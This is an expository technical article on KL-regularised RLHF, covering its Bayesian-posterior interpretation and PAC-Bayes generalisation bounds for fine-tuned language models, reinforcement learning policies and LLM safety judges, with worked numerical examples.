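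Without the penalty, the best model gives only the response with the highest reward, or only the top responses if several tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search for good responses, so a story generator would still tell the same story every time. They cite reports of less fluent and less varied text in tasks from translation to code generation. They acknowledge that someone translating a document may want only the best output, but point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

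### What counts as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret p* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and e^{reward(y)/β} as the likelihood. A reward is not the probability of any data, so they use an imagined event as the evidence, which one can think of as the response turning out to be good. At β = 1, this event has probability e^{reward(y)} given y, so rewards must be zero or negative.

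For some rewards, the event corresponds to something real. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, then p* is the reference model's distribution over texts given that they are inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a text sampled from the reference model is inoffensive.

In the example, with β = 0.5, the original rewards give Z = 1.64, which cannot be a probability. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them −1 and 0 without changing p*. The event then has probability 0.135 given the common response and 1 given the rare one. One could sample from p* by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with its corresponding probability. About 22% would be kept, and 45% of those would be the rare response. Halving β has the same effect as observing the event twice.

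When the reward is a score from a reward model, nobody observes such an event, and the developers choose both the scale of the scores and β. The result is a decision posterior, so the 0.45 is how often to give the rare response, not the probability that it is the best one.

### Does training reach this distribution?

The Bayesian interpretation separates the choice of a target distribution p* from the method of approximating it. Ordinary fine-tuning is variational inference. Its objective equals β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*), so maximising it brings p as close to p* as the network allows. With β = 1 and rewards of at most zero, the objective is an ELBO.

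One can also fine-tune on the reference model's own responses, weighting each by e^{reward(y)/β}. Fan shows that this minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(p*‖p). In the example, the weights are 1 and 7.39. The method works poorly if the sample contains hardly any good responses, so Fan considers a supervised warm-up practically unavoidable.

Sampling from p* avoids fine-tuning the language model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs several copies of an agent in parallel and uses a small network to estimate how much reward each will earn. At intervals it drops unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones, which steers the set towards p*. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, it did better than prompting and, with enough computation, also beat a standard reinforcement learning method. The Bayesian reading therefore has practical uses,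 although the experiments kept only the best run from each set, which is not the same as drawing a sample from p*.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. They point out that maximising reward alone leads to degenerate text, and that a method which minimises KL(p*‖p), and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, achieves comparable results. Their argument is weakened by later practice, in which some developers of reasoning models, whose answers a program can check, have dropped the penalty and still obtained large gains in accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of outputs keeps falling without the penalty. The penalty preserves some variety in a capable base model but lowers its training accuracy, and it may limit how much a weak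 base model learns by keeping it close to where it started.

The KL penalty does not always prevent mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) warns that methods which minimise KL(p‖p*) tend to concentrate on a few solutions. If the network can represent p* exactly, both directions of the divergence have the same optimum. If it cannot, KL(p‖p*) penalises the network heavily for producing responses that are very unlikely under p*, but only mildly for leaving out some good ones.

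Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), narrows the claim: RLHF amounts to conditioning the reference model on the reward "in the limit", where training reaches the optimum. The claim that models trained in practice are best understood this way is stronger. Korbak sees the reference model as a safeguard, because nobody can be sure that a reward is right and human text contains a great deal of information about what people want. Human text also contains people's biases, so this protection depends on the quality of the reference model.

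The 2022 paper notes a finding by Bai and colleagues that the Bayesian view had not explained. During RLHF, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The formula for p* partly explains this. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then for every β, the expected reward under p* is σ√(2KL(p*‖p_ref)) higher than under the reference model. However, this compares the optima for different values of β, and a training run at one β need not pass through them.

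### Responses and parameters

The KL divergence in this objective compares two distributions over responses to a prompt, whereas the one in a PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over parameters. The formulas match, but only the divergence over parameters accounts for choosing a model after seeing the data.

Suppose a reference model has a 10% chance of solving any given maths problem, always with the same correct response for that problem, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. One fine-tuned model has learned a method that solves all such problems. Another has memorised the answers to the training problems and otherwise behaves like the reference model. On the training problems, both models always answer correctly, so each has a reward of 1 and a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. With β = 0.1, the objective is 0.77 for both. On new problems, the first model is always right and the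 second is right 10% of the time. The objective on the training problems is equal for the two models at every value of β, so the penalty alone cannot guarantee performance on new problems.

Drawing a model from ρ and then a response from that model gives a distribution over responses. Its KL divergence from the distribution obtained by starting with π instead is at most KL(ρ‖π). The divergence between the response distributions gives no upper bound on KL(ρ‖π), because networks with different parameters can give identical responses.

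In one artificial case, the response-level penalty does give a guarantee. If n people independently rate every possible response to a prompt between 0 and 1, each response counts as a predictor and the basic PAC-Bayes bound applies with λ = 1/β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected rating of every p is at least its mean observed rating minus

β[KL(p‖p_ref) + ln(1/δ)] + 1/(8βn).

In practice, people rate only a few responses to a few prompts, and the reward model has to fill in the rest.

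### A bound that contains both divergences

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, start from how developers measure the objective. Developers sample k responses to each of n prompts, score them with a learned reward model, and estimate the KL penalty from the log ratio ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)). Because a few extreme log ratios can dominate the estimate, they clip each one to between −τ and τ.

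Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and fix a prior π over parameters without using these prompts and responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ, the measured objective differs from the true one by at most the sum of three errors:

- **Sampling:** (1 + 2βτ)(1 + 1/√k)√([KL(ρ‖π) + ln(8/δ)]/(2n))
- **Reward shift:** the average of C(θ) under ρ, times the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution
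- **Clipping:** β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio

Here C(θ) = √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the fine-tuned model's prompts and responses have moved from the reward model's training distribution. The parameter-level KL divergence appears only in the sampling error, while the response-level log ratio appears in the objective and the clipping error.

If a developer picks one of 20 checkpoints fixed in advance, with equal prior weights, KL(ρ‖π) is ln 20, or about 3.0. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.045. The reward-shift error is often larger. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and was trained on responses from the reference model in the two-response example, the reward-shift error is at most 0.15 for p* and 0.32 for a model that always gives the rare response.

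More prompts reduce the sampling error but not the other two. The reward-shift term grows quickly as the model moves away from the reward model's training distribution, because C(θ) is at least e^{KL/2}, where KL is the divergence from that distribution. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the term exceeds the whole range of rewards once the divergence passes 4.6. A small KL divergence helps but does not guarantee a small term, since a few very large probability ratios can make χ² large while the KL divergence stays small. The reward model's true error is hard to measure because developers have only people's choices between pairs of responses.

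Tang and colleagues derive a rule for τ that balances the sampling error against the clipping error. With the numbers above, and for a single model fixed in advance, the rule clips the most extreme 4.4% of log ratios. They acknowledge that choosing τ from the same sample makes the rule a heuristic, because the theorem assumes a fixed τ. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) instead bases its analysis on how stable the training algorithm is, but assumes that the reward is linear and that the KL penalty is exact.

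### Training on the bound itself

In work first released in October 2025, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, put the parameter-level divergence into the training objective. They studied simulated robots, whose successive movements depend on each other, so the usual assumption of independent examples fails within a run. Their bound includes the mixing time t, roughly the number of steps before the robot's state no longer depends on where it started. For T long runs, rewards of at most 1 per step, and a factor γ that discounts each later step, the penalty is at most

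√(t[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(√2/δ)] / (T(1 − γ²))).

With γ = 0.99, t = 10, a KL divergence of 20, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is 3.4, while the highest possible return is 100. Earlier bounds grew so fast as γ approached 1 that they were vacuous in such settings.

The algorithm maintains a Gaussian distribution over the policy's parameters and adjusts it every 20,000 steps to improve the bound. On four simulated robots, it performed about as well as the standard method it builds on, and the guaranteed return rose during training. Because the prior follows the posterior during training, each guarantee must be computed from runs collected after the current prior was set. Zitouni and colleagues therefore collect new runs for every update. They also have to estimate the mixing time, and the guarantee is invalid if their estimate is too low.

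### Code length in place of the KL term

For a single language model, the parameter-level divergence is ln(1/π(θ)), so the prior has to give that model enough weight without using the data. A code can provide such a prior if it assigns each candidate model its own string of bits and no string is the beginning of another. If a model with a string of b bits gets a weight of 2^{−b}, the weights sum to at most one, by Kraft's inequality. The KL term for that model is then at most b ln 2, so each extra bit raises this limit by about 0.69. Memorising thousands of unrelated answers usually takes a longer string than storing one general method, a difference that the response-level penalty did not measure.

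*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces such bounds for neural networks to work by Zhou and colleagues in 2019. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used a prior for image classifiers based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute that length, but the length of any working code for the model is an upper limit on it. Lotfi and colleagues later extended the method to language models.

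Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the idea to a model with four billion parameters, using tasks whose answers a program can check. A difficulty is that the randomness in the model's answers seems to depend on the model under test. They solved this by adding random numbers from a fixed distribution to the scores of the possible next tokens and choosing the token with the highest total, which gives each token its usual probability. They could then treat the random numbers as part of the data and use a union bound to cover every model.

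With n prompts, k answers per prompt and a code of b bits, the true accuracy of every model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least its measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k)√([b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)]/(2n)).

The term 2 ln b pays for marking where the code ends.

To get short codes, Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter, a set of adjustable weights added to the frozen base model, and then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate the resulting model. The small adapter had 3,984 weights, each rounded to one of five values. It kept 84–97% of the large adapter's accuracy, while the large adapter's code was on average 14,796 times as long. At that ratio, the maths penalty for the large adapter would be more than nine times the full accuracy scale.

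The last column of the table comes from their formula with δ = 0.05 and 64 answers per prompt. It includes a 2.2-point allowance for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts.

| Task | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Gap below measured accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
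| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The guarantees also depend on how the adapter's numbers are encoded. If every number in the maths adapter took three bits, with no shorter codes for common values, the gap would be 13.0 points.

The guarantee does not depend on how the model was trained, because the bound uses only the code length, the measured accuracy and the numbers of prompts and answers. Zhu and colleagues trained the large adapter without a KL penalty, and the small one by reducing a response-level KL divergence from the large model.

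The base model adds no bits, because the code describes only the change to it. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to judges, which are models that decide whether another model's output is safe. In one configuration, an adapter for a model with eight billion parameters has one two-bit number for each of 32 layers. The code takes 576 bits if every layer has its own scale, and 80 if all layers share one. Including the extra length needed to mark where the code ends, sharing the scale reduces the KL term from 410 to 63. If such a judge made errors on 10% of 10,000 labelled examples, this would lower their bound on its true error rate from 20.8% to 14.0%. Across five judge models and four benchmarks, they found that the complexity of the adapter affected the bounds more than the size of the base model did.

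Certifying a whole language model is harder, because the code must describe everything the model learned in pre-training. *Requential Coding* (2026) shortens the code by using training data that the models themselves generate. For models trained on two billion tokens of web text, the bound on log loss per token improved from 1.51 to 1.38 as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Bounds based on rounding the weights of models trained in the usual way got worse with size.

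As with image classifiers, a held-out test would give a tighter guarantee for one finished model. With 4,096 new prompts and 64 answers to each, the gap would be about 2.4 points. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be scarce, and that a held-out test provides little information about which properties help a model generalise.

Both bounds require the usual PAC-Bayes conditions, including that the base model must not depend on the sample, as Lamb and colleagues state. This may be a problem for the results of Zhu and colleagues. Their base model dates from 2026, and many of their maths and general-knowledge questions come from public collections released years earlier. If those questions were in the base model's pre-training data, its measured accuracy on them could be too high, and the bound would not correct for that.
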